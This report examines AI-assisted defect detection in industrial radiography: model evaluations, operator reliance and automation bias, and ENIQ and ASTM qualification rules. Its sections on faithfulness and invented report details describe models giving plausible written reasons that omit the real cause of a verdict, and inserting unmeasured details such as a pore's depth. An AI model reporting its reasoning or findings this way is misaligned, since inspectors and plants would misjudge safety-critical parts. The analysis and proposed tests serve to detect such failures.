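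These figures describe one small model from 2025 and one way of training it. *Can Its Own Misses Teach an MLLM to Find Small Brain Metastases?* (2026), a medical study, reports much better results from a model with only 4 billion weights. Software assigned a cause to each of the model's misses. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then proposed and made a change, and a fixed rule determined whether it was kept. After 15 rounds, the small model found 91% of tumours between 0.1 and 1 millilitre in volume, with one false call per scan, and outperformed much larger general models.

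This success depended on labelled examples, from which the software could identify the tumours the model had missed. A model that rereads its own output on an unlabelled production radiograph has no such information. A plant could still use the method between inspections, with flaws it later found by CT or by cutting parts open as the labelled examples.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of a 2026 language model on industrial radiographs. In their 2026 review, *Application status and prospects of vision-language models in welding defect detection*, Wen, Wang and Yu conclude that vision-language models still extract too little information from X-ray and ultrasonic images, are slow, and locate defects less precisely than conventional detectors. They recommend using conventional methods to find defects and language models to interpret them and write the reports.

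The closest X-ray results concern airport baggage. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) compares how well several models place boxes around prohibited items. The 7-billion-weight model that InsightX Agent uses scored 50.3. A Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion weights did only modestly better, at 58.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.6. Extra training on pairs of X-ray views raised the small model's score to 55.1. These scores don't predict performance on castings, because a knife in a suitcase is much easier to detect than a small pore.

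*LDU-Bench* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on images from chip manufacturing. The models were fairly reliable at deciding whether an image contained a defect, but less reliable at describing its shape, locating it and naming a cause that the image supported. An inspection report needs all of these, so a correct verdict on whether a defect is present is weak evidence that the rest of the report is right.

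Some plants can't send their images to an outside provider, so they can only use models small enough to run on site. *RobustMAD* (2026) tested such models on industrial inspection images, some of poor quality, and included questions that couldn't be answered from the image. The best models outperformed GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model, but still fell short of what safety-critical use requires.

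### Whether the written reason is the real reason

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the input and the text so far. InsightX Agent writes its analysis of a box before its verdict, so the analysis can influence the verdict. But the verdict may depend mainly on something the analysis leaves out, such as the detector's score. The analysis would then be plausible without being faithful, as a heatmap can be.

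Because of how it was trained, the model is likely to give plausible reasons for its verdicts. Every diagnostic statement in the sample reports had to be supported by visible features, and the training penalised outputs that departed from the template. A model can meet both requirements by learning which features usually accompany each verdict, even if it did not use those features to reach a particular verdict.

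In one of the published cases, the model rejected a box partly because the detector had scored it much lower than its neighbour. A tester could measure the score's influence by submitting the same radiograph and box twice, first with a score of 0.47 and then with 0.90. If the verdict changed from "uncertain" to "confirmed" while the explanation included only shape and contrast, the explanation would have omitted the real cause. If the model rejected a spot as an edge effect, the tester could paint over the edge and run the review again to see whether the verdict changed. Liu and colleagues support their claim of better interpretability with case studies, which cannot show whether the explanations give the real causes of the verdicts.

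Checking a model's individual statements can still leave unsupported guesses in its text. *CLOSE* (2026) describes a self-check on the objects a model names while describing a photograph. In one example, the check removed an invented mobile phone and kept every real object. In another, the model had described a kitchen appliance as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". The check correctly rejected "toaster", then "oven", then "microwave", but the model kept guessing until the check made no decision, and the final text suggested a coffee maker or blender. A report on a casting could similarly go from "pore" to "shrinkage" to "inclusion" without any new evidence.

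A record of the software's steps is easier to verify than a written reason. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chest CT that calls separate tools and saves every call and intermediate result, so a reader can see which tool reported a finding and run it again. The system's macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 over the types of finding, was 5.8 points higher than an earlier model's, or 35.4% in relative terms. These figures imply a rise from about 16% to about 22%, so many of the findings were still wrong or missing. A complete record helps a reader trace an error only if the reader has a reason to look for one.

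### Invented details in reports

Language models can also write the inspection report without reviewing the detections. The Fraunhofer demonstrator in *XAI-Enabled Inspection Agent for Automated Defect Detection and Intelligent Reporting* uses one to produce reports that comply with standards. However, the model may fill gaps with typical phrases. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), a medical paper, explains that a model trained to write reports learns to interpret images and imitate the usual phrasing at the same time, so its text can read well while omitting an abnormality or describing it wrongly.

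Access to the right documents reduces some of these errors. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) covers surface damage on wind turbine blades. When the software looked up the relevant procedures in a collection of 42 before writing, compliance with required procedures rose from 41% to 89%, and a measure abbreviated HR, presumably the hallucination rate, fell from 18% to 4%. Looking up a procedure can correct a wrong repair instruction but not a wrong description of the damage.

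In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) tried to prevent unsupported findings in chest X-ray reports by keeping the image from the language model. A classifier first computes a probability for each of 14 conditions, and Grad-CAM assigns each positive finding to a region of the chest. The language model receives only a list giving each condition's name, its probability, its region and whether the probability exceeds the threshold. The language model could still report a condition that the classifier did not find, but a reader could detect this by comparing the report with the list.

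The comparison does not cover the rest of the text. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy show a report that describes the heart as less than half as wide as the chest, although no part of the system had measured either. This example comes from a second version of their system, in which a single language model receives the image and performs every step, so it does not show how often the text-only version adds unsupported details. But the same could happen with a casting. A language model given the entry "pore, 0.82, upper left" could write that the pore has no connection to the surface, which would matter for a part that has to be leak-tight. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy warn that a reader who has checked one correct finding will tend to trust the sentence next to it.

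A report can also match the classifier's output exactly and still be wrong. On 12,000 test images, the classifier gave no positive result for 11 of the 14 conditions at a threshold of 0.5. One of these conditions was an enlarged heart, which was present in about 320 images. The system lists conditions below the threshold as negative findings, so the reports on all of these images would have ruled out an enlarged heart. The classifier ranked images fairly well by how likely they were to show the condition (AUC 0.83), so lowering the threshold for it would have helped more than any change to the language model.

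Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added an automatic check of the text to their system for steel surfaces. The language model receives the defect type, its score, its lead over the second most likely type, the severity and the recommended decision. The software then compares the finished report with these entries and replaces it with a fixed template if they disagree. In 100 test cases, every report passed. By the same calculation as for the test with 29 flaws, this shows with 95% confidence that at least 97% of reports would pass under the same conditions.

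The check found no errors, so the result does not show how well it catches them. The check also compares the report with the record, not with the steel itself, so a report that repeated a wrong defect type from the record would still pass. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 38.5% when the group added strong blur, noise and brightness changes to the test images.

The system looks up each defect's severity in a table where every scratch is "low" and every inclusion is "medium", whatever its size. If the score is high enough, the system recommends "accept" for a scratch. A report that calls a scratch minor therefore agrees with the record, but it might mislead a reader into assuming that someone had measured the scratch's depth.

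To test such a check, developers would have to insert errors into reports. They could change "inclusion" to "scratch" in some, "rework" to "accept" in others, and add an invented depth in millimetres to the rest. The invented depth is the hardest to catch because the record has no depth entry to compare it with.

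## How operators use the detector's output

Even an accurate detector that explains its results well improves an inspection only if operators respond to it correctly. They can accept its mistakes or overrule its correct results, and trainee inspectors did both in an experiment with planted errors. Most of the evidence comes from eddy current, ultrasonic, airport and medical images, so it shows what mistakes people can make with such aids, but not how often they make them with industrial radiographs. Whether operators examine the image before or after seeing the detector's marks also matters, because an operator who looks only at marked regions can't find what the detector missed.

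### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the detector gives correct results, and reliance is the extent to which the operator acts on those results without checking them. Operators may accept the bounding boxes of a detector they distrust because the production line keeps moving, or search every image themselves even though they trust the detector.

*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes two kinds of inappropriate reliance on an automated aid. Overuse, which the research literature calls misuse, means accepting the aid's results uncritically, even when they are wrong. Disuse means ignoring or changing correct results. One cause of overuse is automation bias, the tendency to use the aid's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information oneself. An operator may then overlook a flaw because the aid did not mark it, or accept an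 incorrect mark or measurement.

The aim is for operators to accept the detector's correct boxes and reject its wrong ones. Accepting boxes at a rate that matches the detector's reliability is not enough. If 75% of the boxes are correct, an operator who accepts every box is right 75% of the time, while one who accepts a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). An operator who could tell correct boxes from wrong ones would also accept 75%, but would always be right. More trust therefore helps if operators are rejecting correct boxes, but does harm if they already accept wrong ones.

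### Trainees and seven planted errors

Bertović tested how much 70 trainee inspectors relied on a supposed automated aid. The images came from eddy current testing rather than X-ray inspection. Eddy current testing induces electric currents in metal and detects flaws by how they disturb the currents. Seven images of welds contained 36 real indications. The trainees received a report listing the position and size of each indication, and pictures with the indications marked. After half an hour of training, they had to check whether the aid had found every indication and measured it correctly.

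Bertović had in fact prepared the reports herself and planted seven errors: three misses, two wrong sizes and two false calls. She told half the trainees that the aid's results had almost always been correct in the past, and the other half that the results were not always correct. Software recorded the trainees' screens to show which indications they zoomed in on and measured.

She excluded two trainees who had changed nearly every size, which left 68. On average, they accepted 1.75 of the three misses, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false calls. In total, they accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, or 54%. Every trainee accepted at least one error. The table compares the aid's report with the average result after the trainees had checked it.

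| | Aid's report | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Indications missed | 3 | 2.1 |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 4.8 |
| False calls | 2 | 1.5 |
| Share of indications found | 91% | 94% |
| Share of found indications sized correctly | 94% | 86% |

The trainees improved detection slightly but made the sizing worse. About 71% of them changed at least one correct size. Bertović suspects that many had misunderstood the sizing rule or made mistakes with the spreadsheet, in which case the changes would not be a sign of distrust.

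What trainees were told about the aid made no significant difference to how they rated its performance afterwards. They may have relied on their own experience instead, because the first planted error always came among the first ten indications. Trainees who noticed an error early went on to accept fewer errors (an average of 2.9, compared with 4.1 for the others). Noticing an early error may make people more careful, but trainees who were already careful would also notice errors sooner and more often.

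In the 44 usable recordings, 57% of the trainees zoomed in on every indication and 39% measured every one. Trainees who accepted two or three of the planted misses had checked significantly less than those who accepted one or none. Bertović interprets this as a sign of complacency, meaning too little checking of an aid that seems to work.

The experiment had no control group, so it is unclear how many flaws the trainees would have missed without the aid. Another experiment in the same dissertation offers a rough comparison. Participants who read ultrasonic images without an aid missed an average of one indication out of 37, made no false calls, and got five or six sizes wrong. The sizing errors in the eddy current study may therefore be ordinary measuring mistakes, while the additional misses and false calls are what automation bias would produce. This evidence is weak because the two experiments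 used different images.

A study of mammograms, which are X-ray images, did include readings without the aid. Bertović reports that Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave experienced readers 60 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The aid marked 10 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11, and left 9 unmarked. Readers who saw the aid's marks found significantly fewer of the cancers it had marked wrongly or left unmarked than readers who worked without it. An aid that fails on two thirds of the cancers is much worse than a usable defect detector, but the result shows that experienced readers can miss something because an aid did not mark it.

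### Experts and novices at the airport

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Each person looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that either framed the whole bag or drew a box around the suspected item, and they could switch it off at any time. The aid was right in 75% of cases. It sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong item, but it always gave an alarm when a weapon was present.

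The researchers measured performance by $d'$, which is zero for guessing and rises as people separate the two kinds of bag better. It is calculated from the hit rate $H$ and the false alarm rate $F$:

$d' = z(H) - z(F)$

Here $z$ converts a rate into the matching point on a normal distribution. A second value, $c = -\frac{1}{2}(z(H)+z(F))$, is positive if people tend to pass bags and negative if they tend to stop them. The last two rows of the table give approximate rates calculated from these two values.

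| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| $c$ | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Weapons located correctly | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Bags with a weapon stopped | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Harmless bags stopped | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The aid clearly helped the students, although they remained far behind the screeners. The screeners stopped more bags of both kinds, so their $d'$ hardly changed. In this respect, the aid had the same effect on the screeners as lowering a detector's threshold. The paper's discussion describes a shift towards fewer alarms, which contradicts its table. A plant could see a similar pattern if it judged a detector by new staff's results and then gave it to experienced operators.

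The study also compared trust with behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, the screeners rated their trust in the aid at 4.3 and the students at 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and the students with 58%. When the aid reported no weapon, the screeners agreed in 96% of cases and the students in 88%. Students who trusted the aid more tended to agree with more of its alarms (a correlation of 0.56). There was no such relationship among the screeners (−0.06), although that calculation included only 12 screeners.

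Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners relied on the aid more than the students did because they could judge its reliability better. But the difference between the groups may reflect skill alone, because people can agree with an aid without relying on it. If the aid's errors were split equally between false alarms and wrongly placed marks, a screener who ignored it would still have agreed with about 62% of its alarms, and a student with about 40%. This gap is at least as large as the measured one. To measure reliance, researchers have to record what people decide before and after they see the aid's output.

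The aid never missed a weapon, so the study does not show how screeners behave when an aid misses something, which is the more dangerous case in defect inspection.

### One detector and one operator

An invented example shows how much depends on the way the two readings are combined. Suppose 1,000 defects pass through a plant. On its own, the detector misses 5% of them and the operator misses 10%. If both examine every image in full and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

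$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$

or 0.5%. Both find 855 of the defects, the detector alone finds 95, the operator alone finds 45, and 5 go unnoticed.

An operator who looks only at marked regions misses the 45 defects that a full reading would have caught after the detector missed them. At least 50 defects then go unnoticed, ten times as many as with two full readings. If the operator recognises all the marked defects as real, the total is still half the 100 that the operator would miss without a detector. An operator who dismissed 10% of the marked defects would miss another 95, for a total of 145, which is more than without the detector.

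It is optimistic to assume that the detector and the operator miss defects independently, because faint cracks are hard for both to detect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 defects are hard to detect. The detector misses 40 of these and 10 of the others, while the operator misses 70 of the hard ones and 30 of the others, so their overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they miss about 28 of the same defects (100 × 0.4 × 0.7, plus a fraction of one from the easy group). That is 2.8% of all defects, compared with 0.5% if their misses were independent across all 1,000.

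If the two readings are independent, a plant can use its records to estimate how many defects both readers missed. It multiplies the number that only the first reader found by the number that only the second found, then divides by the number both found. This gives 45 × 95/855 = 5, which is correct. In the example with hard defects, the same formula gives about 2, but the true number is 28. A small number of disagreements is therefore poor evidence that few defects get through. To find out how many do, the plant would have to insert known flaws or examine some of the parts with CT.

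### Reading before, with or after the detector

An operator who reads the image before seeing the detector's boxes searches it independently. With the boxes already on the screen, the operator may still search the rest of the image, but probably less thoroughly. An operator who reads only what the detector has marked does not search the rest.

The table continues the example with independent misses, on the assumption that the operator wrongly dismisses 19 correct boxes in each case. When the operator reads with the boxes, the assumed miss rate for unmarked defects is 40% instead of the usual 10%.

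| When the operator reads | Found by neither | Correct boxes dismissed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the boxes | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| With the boxes on screen | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| After, marked regions only | 50 | 19 | 69 |

Reading first produces the fewest misses but takes the most time, because the operator examines every image in full and then checks the boxes. The software has to hide the boxes until the operator has saved a first set of marks. It should keep those marks even where the detector found nothing, or the operator may delete a correct one because the detector did not confirm it. The saved marks would also show which decisions the operator changed after seeing the boxes, the measure of reliance that the airport study lacked.

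The first reader might make less effort, knowing that someone or something else will check the image. Bertović tested this by having participants read 20 ultrasonic images twice, once believing they worked alone and once believing a human partner would repeat the task after them. They did equally well both times.

In a related experiment, 55 people checked a report, supposedly by a colleague, that contained 13 planted errors. Half of them believed that the colleague had many years of experience, but this made no significant difference. The checkers found more indications than the report contained and removed some of its false calls, so seeing earlier marks does not always make the second reader careless. However, about a third of the report was wrong, and the checkers rated their own work higher than their colleague's. They would have less reason to doubt a detector that is wrong much less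 often.

### Leaving part of the decision to software

Some systems give the operator only the doubtful cases. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) compared three levels of automation on two carbon fibre parts with 36 artificial defects. At the first level, the networks suggest regions and the operator reviews all the data. At the second, the software accepts every region on which two networks agree, and the operator decides on the rest. At the third, another network settles the disagreements and the operator only supervises.

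One of the two networks found all 36 defects, while the other missed three. At the second level, they agreed on 33 defects and disagreed on 14 regions, of which 3 were defects and 11 were false calls. The study reports no missed defects at this level, but that result depends on an operator judging all 14 regions correctly, which the study did not test. Real operators could do worse, because someone who has just dismissed several false calls in a row might dismiss a real defect too.

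The third level also ended with no misses and no false calls, and the analysis took 94 seconds for one part and 57 for the other. By the same calculation as for the test with 29 flaws, finding 36 out of 36 shows with 95% confidence only that the system finds at least 92% of such defects. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because 24 of the 36 were plastic inserts of the same size in the same part. At the second and third levels, a defect that both networks miss never reaches the operator. Two networks are less likely to miss the same defect if they examine different views of the data, as these did, but some defects are faint in every view.

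Higher levels of automation require better evidence that the networks are reliable, because an operator who reviews less of the data can correct fewer mistakes, however much the operator trusts the networks. Tunukovic and colleagues state instead that higher levels require more trust in the networks.

In some CT inspections of cast parts, software marks suspected defects and rejects the part, then an operator makes a second decision so that the plant does not scrap too many good parts. Sabrowsky-Hirsch, Holom and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Classification of XCT Images in Manufacturing*, trained a network to imitate these second decisions, using 19,459 records of suspected defects in seven classes. On test records, the network matched the operator's decision in 92% of cases and the class of defect in 93%. They estimate that it could reliably relabel 11% of the defects reported in production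 and suggest a class for another 57%.

The 92% measures how well the network matches operators' verdicts, including any regular mistakes, not how well it identifies the true state of the parts. Some of the disagreement may be due to the operators, since radiographers do not always repeat their own verdicts. The records also contain only defects that the existing software had marked, so the network can't recover defects that the software missed. The group proposes relabelling only the cases where the network is most reliable, which limits the damage from its errors and leaves the difficult cases to people.

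### False calls, time pressure and loss of skill

Operators learn from false calls to dismiss the detector's boxes. In the earlier example, where one radiograph in 100 has a flaw, the detector made about ten false calls for every correct one. An operator who dismissed every box would be right ten times out of eleven but would miss every defect. Bertović cites research suggesting that people stop trusting aids whose reliability is below about 70%, but also an experiment in which people overused an aid equally at 60%, 75% and 90% reliability. The threshold, if there is one, probably depends on the task and on how serious an error would be.

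Misses affect operators' confidence differently from false calls, because operators rarely learn about the misses. An operator who checks a box can usually tell whether it is a false call, but a missed crack is discovered only through a later inspection or a failure. Daily experience can therefore make operators trust the boxes less and the images without boxes more, even though the misses are in those images.

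A reliable aid also gives people less reason to check. In one study that Bertović cites, participants noticed fewer of an automated system's failures as its reliability rose from 35% to 95%. Better detectors make fewer errors, so the final result can improve even when the operator catches a smaller share of them. If a detector goes from missing 10% of defects to missing 2%, and the operator goes from catching 80% of those misses to catching 40%, the share of all defects that get through falls from 2% to 1.2%. A plant that assumed the operator still caught 80% would expect 0.4%.

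Time pressure makes it tempting to check only the boxes. Suppose an operator has 400 radiographs to read in a shift. At one minute each, full readings would take six hours and 40 minutes. At the rates in the example above, the detector would draw about 44 boxes, and checking each for 30 seconds would take 22 minutes. An operator who falls behind can save hours by skipping the rest of the image, and the records would still look complete because every box would have a verdict. Bertović notes that insufficient checking is most common when people have a high workload and a reliable aid. A plant that counts on two full readings must therefore allow time for both.

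Operators who seldom read whole images may also lose the ability to do so. In her 2025 talk *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, Bertovic names loss of skill as one of the main challenges of AI in inspection. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), cited by Tunukovic and colleagues, people who had relied on automation did worse at the manual task than those who had worked without it. Tunukovic and colleagues also cite a proposal to hand control back to people at intervals. In X-ray inspection, the software could hide the boxes on a random sample of images, which would give operators practice and let the plant measure how many defects they find unaided.

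European rules already require airport screeners to complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, according to Chavaillaz and colleagues. They also cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners, whose detection improved quickly during roughly the first 50 hours of computer training and slowly after that. For operators who work with a detector, the practice images should include some that the detector gets wrong. Bertović cites evidence that people check an aid more after experiencing its failures during training, whereas telling them it can fail does little to reduce automation bias.

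### Stated trust and measured performance

Developers often add scores, heatmaps or written reasons in the hope that operators will make better decisions. Testing this requires measuring whether operators find more defects or dismiss more false calls with an explanation than without one, which none of the evaluations discussed here did. Adapt-WeldNet's auditors only rated explanations, the users at the aerospace weld site only compared the marks with their own analysis, and InsightX Agent had no user test.

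An explanation can also raise operators' trust while lowering their performance. If a convincing heatmap made operators accept 98% of the correct boxes instead of 95%, but also 60% of the false calls instead of 30%, they would scrap more good parts. They would also report more confidence in the detector, so the heatmap would look like an improvement if it were judged only by a questionnaire.

In *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, Aharari (2026) proposes showing more explanation when the network is less confident or an error would be more serious. The idea comes from two food production lines, one for trays of seafood and one for packages with an oxygen indicator. Above a confidence of 0.90, the operator sees only the verdict and a few basic figures. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the display adds faint marks and optional details. It shows the full evidence automatically when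 confidence is 0.60 or below, or when the risk is high and confidence is 0.90 or below.

Showing operators less information when the classifier is more confident could save time and prevent them from tiring of alerts, but it gives them the least information about confident errors. If a classifier labels a cracked weld as sound with a confidence of 0.98, the operator sees only "OK", even on a high-risk part. The confidence thresholds also make sense only if the scores are calibrated for that production line. Aharari outlines an evaluation that would measure errors, response times, workload and trust, but reports no results from users.

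A controlled test of X-ray inspection could show operators the same radiographs with boxes alone, with scores, with heatmaps or with text. Operators would see these versions in random order, with enough time between readings to forget the images. Using implanted or simulated flaws, testers could count misses and false calls separately for cases where the detector was right and cases where it was wrong, since an explanation that helps operators when the detector is right may harm their performance when it is wrong.

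Such a test needs many flaws. To show that a display lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive result and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each display would need about

$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{0.05^2} = 431$

independent readings of a flaw. If the detector misses 5% of flaws, only about 22 of these readings would involve a flaw it missed. Testers could add more detector errors, but operators would soon notice and check more carefully than they would in production. In Bertović's eddy current experiment, the aid was wrong on 18% of the items, and she recommends that future studies let the aid work correctly for longer before it fails, or plant only a single error. Each operator would then provide just one useful observation, so the test would need hundreds of qualified operators instead of hundreds of flaws.

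## Qualification rules for detectors in service

In nuclear power and some other industries, a plant must convince an independent body that an inspection works before relying on it, a process called qualification. The rules allow neural networks only if they stop learning first, so that the version in use is the version that was tested. They require evidence that the system finds flaws, but much less evidence about why it marked a particular spot or whether its scores can be read as probabilities. The best-documented use of a qualified network is in ultrasonic inspection at a Swedish nuclear power station, not in X-ray inspection.

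### How an inspection system gets approved

The utility-led European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) sets out the general procedure for European nuclear plants in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). The utility first specifies the component, the defects that the inspection must find and the required performance. A panel of experts, called the qualification body, then assesses the equipment, the written procedure and the people. ENIQ considers qualification impossible if nobody can specify the types and positions of the defects.

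The evidence comes partly from a technical justification, a written argument that the inspection can do what it is supposed to do. It may draw on physical reasoning, simulations, laboratory tests and experience from earlier inspections. It also identifies the conditions that strongly affect the result and the range within which each may vary. For radiography, these conditions would include tube voltage and wall thickness.

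The rest of the evidence comes from trials on test pieces with known flaws, normally including those that experts judge hardest to find. For equipment and procedures, ENIQ prefers open trials, in which the inspection team knows about the flaws and has to explain its results in detail. It regards blind trials, in which the team does not know where the flaws are, as a realistic test of how people, equipment and procedure work together.

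Test pieces can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur, so the technical justification has to show that an inspection that finds those flaws would also find the others. This can often be argued from physics. For example, a radiograph that shows a crack 0.02 mm wide will also show a wider one at the same angle. Such reasoning can't be relied on for a neural network, as Lindgren and Zach's test with unfamiliar shapes showed.

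A successful qualification ends with a certificate, which must state any limits, for example that the system meets the requirements for detection but not for sizing. Certificates for equipment and procedures can remain valid indefinitely if nothing changes, but ENIQ recommends that personnel certificates expire. Where the law requires qualification, the certificate is only supporting evidence, and the regulator still has to approve the inspection.

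### ASTM's guide for digital radiography

ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021), known as E3327, deals directly with X-ray images. It covers assisted defect recognition, in which software helps an operator decide. It excludes applications where software accepts or rejects parts without human review. ASTM considers many of the same ideas relevant to those applications, but warns that such applications may need additional tests or controls.

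The boundary between software that assists operators and software that makes the decision is not always clear. If operators open only the radiographs on which the detector has drawn a box, they judge every box, but parts without boxes pass without anyone looking at them. The software has in effect made the decision for those parts.

ASTM allows deep learning only if training ends before qualification and all parameters stay fixed afterwards. Taken literally, this rule covers the network's weights, the score threshold and the calibration temperature. A plant that adjusts its scores to a new defect rate would be changing a qualified system. A language model that reviews the boxes would also have to stay fixed, which a plant can't ensure if an outside provider updates the model.

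The plant should measure its existing inspection first, so it can tell whether the software is an improvement. It should then test the new system as it will be used, including the operators' decisions if operators take part. The main measures are recall, which ASTM calls the true positive rate, and the false positive rate, both with confidence bounds. For an expected recall of 95%, the plant needs 142 flaws to get a lower bound of about 90%, and 2,181 for about 94%. ASTM also accepts probability of detection (POD) studies, which need fewer flaws but assume that a single property, usually size, largely determines whether the system finds a flaw. ASTM considers plain recall more robust if there are several defect types or if the background varies a lot.

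ASTM recommends choosing the test images with a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic list of what could go wrong. In its worked example, the software has to find pores and foreign material as small as 0.5 mm in a part. The test images should therefore include at least 10 pores close to this size, 20 flaws within 0.25 mm of the part's edge, and 20 close to a step in wall thickness. A fuller design combines two sizes, two levels of contrast, two positions in the image, two positions in the part and three kinds of background, which gives 48 combinations for each type of flaw. Simulated images can cover combinations that rarely occur in production.

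These numbers do more to ensure variety than to give certainty about detection rates. If the system found all 10 small pores, the calculation used for the 29-flaw test would give 95% confidence only that it finds at least 74% of such pores. If it found all of 20 flaws, the figure would be 86%.

If a test image leads the developer to change the system, ASTM requires that the image move from the qualification set to the training set. This keeps developers from tuning a network to the images used to qualify it, but it also means that a developer who retrains because the network missed flaws near an edge has to find new examples of edge flaws for the next attempt.

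To guard against careless operators, the software in the same worked example does not register an inspection as complete until the operator has ticked a check box for every mark. This prevents skipped boxes, but it does not make the operator search the rest of the image.

ASTM's *Revision of E3327/E3327M-21* (2024) records that work on a new edition began on 22 March 2024 to extend the guide from radiography to digital data from all test methods. The stated purpose does not mention networks that keep learning, and the entry lists neither a ballot nor a status. The Japanese standards association (JSA) still lists the 2021 edition in the contents of ASTM's 2026 annual book, so that edition appears to be current.

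### ENIQ's recommendations for machine learning

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (Recommended Practice 13, 2021) applies to any inspection method. ENIQ wrote it for operating nuclear plants but considers its principles suitable for manufacturing too. The document distinguishes four ways of using a network.

| Role of the network | What the operator reads | What needs qualification |
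|---|---|---|
| Separate second analysis | All the data, independently | The network, if its results could influence the operator |
| Alerts during reading | All the data, with the marks | The network |
| Preselection | Only the marked areas | Above all detection and position |
| Fully automatic analysis | Nothing | Detection, position, type and size |

ENIQ concludes that qualification is necessary in every case, even when the network provides only a separate second analysis and a person still reads everything, because the operator may not remain independent of the network's results. With preselection, the inspection depends on the network for the areas it leaves unmarked. ENIQ explicitly addresses this case, which ASTM's distinction between assisted and automated recognition leaves unclear.

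The developer needs three separate data sets. The network learns from the training set, and the developer monitors its progress with the test set. The qualification body controls the third set and uses it only for qualification. The training data should cover the whole inspection task, include representative examples of flaws and sound material, and contain no bias that could harm the results. Developers must disclose any simulated or altered images, which would include virtual flaws like those in the aerospace weld study. ENIQ sets no minimum number of images, but it suggests showing how performance improves as the training data grow, which indicates whether more data would help.

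ENIQ does not expect developers to define and justify every parameter. Once the network is frozen, the qualification body can treat it like any other software package with a version number. But developers have to describe the algorithm well enough for others to judge how it might fail, and show by experiment how the main influences affect its decisions. They should also estimate how much the results depend on the particular training data, for example by training several networks on different parts of it.

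ENIQ recommends a single blind trial instead of one open and one blind trial, because the operator has a smaller role. The qualification body might require the system to find every flaw at or above the target size, and can add smaller flaws to see how much margin the system has. The hardest flaws for a network may differ from the hardest for a person, so ENIQ suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases.

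The April 2026 methodology adds this document to its list of recommended practices but does not adapt its main text to machine learning, and the two are not fully consistent. Under the methodology, open trials are still preferred for procedures, and a procedure cannot be qualified unless it describes every decision step in full, because the result could otherwise depend too much on the expert who evaluates the data. A frozen network removes that dependence on a person, but nobody can write down its decision steps in readable form. The recommended practice avoids the problem by treating the network as software. A strict reader of the methodology could still object, and ENIQ leaves national organisations free to use its recommended practices as they see fit.

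### Guidance from classification societies

Classification societies publish technical rules for ships and check whether ships meet them. Lloyd's Register, one such society, has issued a guidance note on machine learning in non-destructive examination. According to its public summary, the note covers development, validation, use and governance, and lists explainability, data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight as matters to consider. Responsibility for the result stays with qualified people and organisations. The note is advisory and does not replace any mandatory qualification.

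The binding requirements concern the inspection method as a whole. Amin (2026) explains in *Acceptance and adoption of new and advanced NDE in maritime* that the international association of classification societies has a common requirement for advanced testing, including digital radiography, on ships contracted since 1 July 2021. Lloyd's Register asks for a qualification and demonstration programme that shows "reasonable equivalence" to existing methods in detecting and sizing flaws. Equivalence is a modest standard if the existing method relies on an operator who misses 10% of the defects. Showing it also requires measuring what that operator misses, as ASTM recommends.

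*NI692 Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from Bureau Veritas, another classification society, describes the life cycle of machine-learning systems and recommends how to assess them, with examples of risk assessments. It is not specific to inspection.

### When a new type of defect appears

Suppose a plant inspects castings with a qualified detector trained on pores and shrinkage. After a change in the melting process, a CT scan reveals thin oxide films that the detector did not mark.

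Even if nobody retrains the network, its qualification covers only the defects that the plant specified. Under ENIQ's methodology, the plant has to update the qualification file if the specified defects change or if experience contradicts the earlier evidence. Until the file covers oxide films, the plant has no evidence that the detector finds them, so operators would have to search whole images for them, or the plant would need another method.

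The developer now needs examples of oxide films. Under ASTM's guide, the developer adds these films to the failure analysis and can supplement real images with simulated ones. If the plant has 40 real examples and uses 30 for training, 10 remain for qualification, and finding all 10 would show a detection rate of at least 74%. Finding all of 29 would show at least 90%, but keeping that many for qualification leaves only 11 for training. Simulated films can ease the shortage in training more safely than in the final test, where an unrealistic film would make the result misleading.

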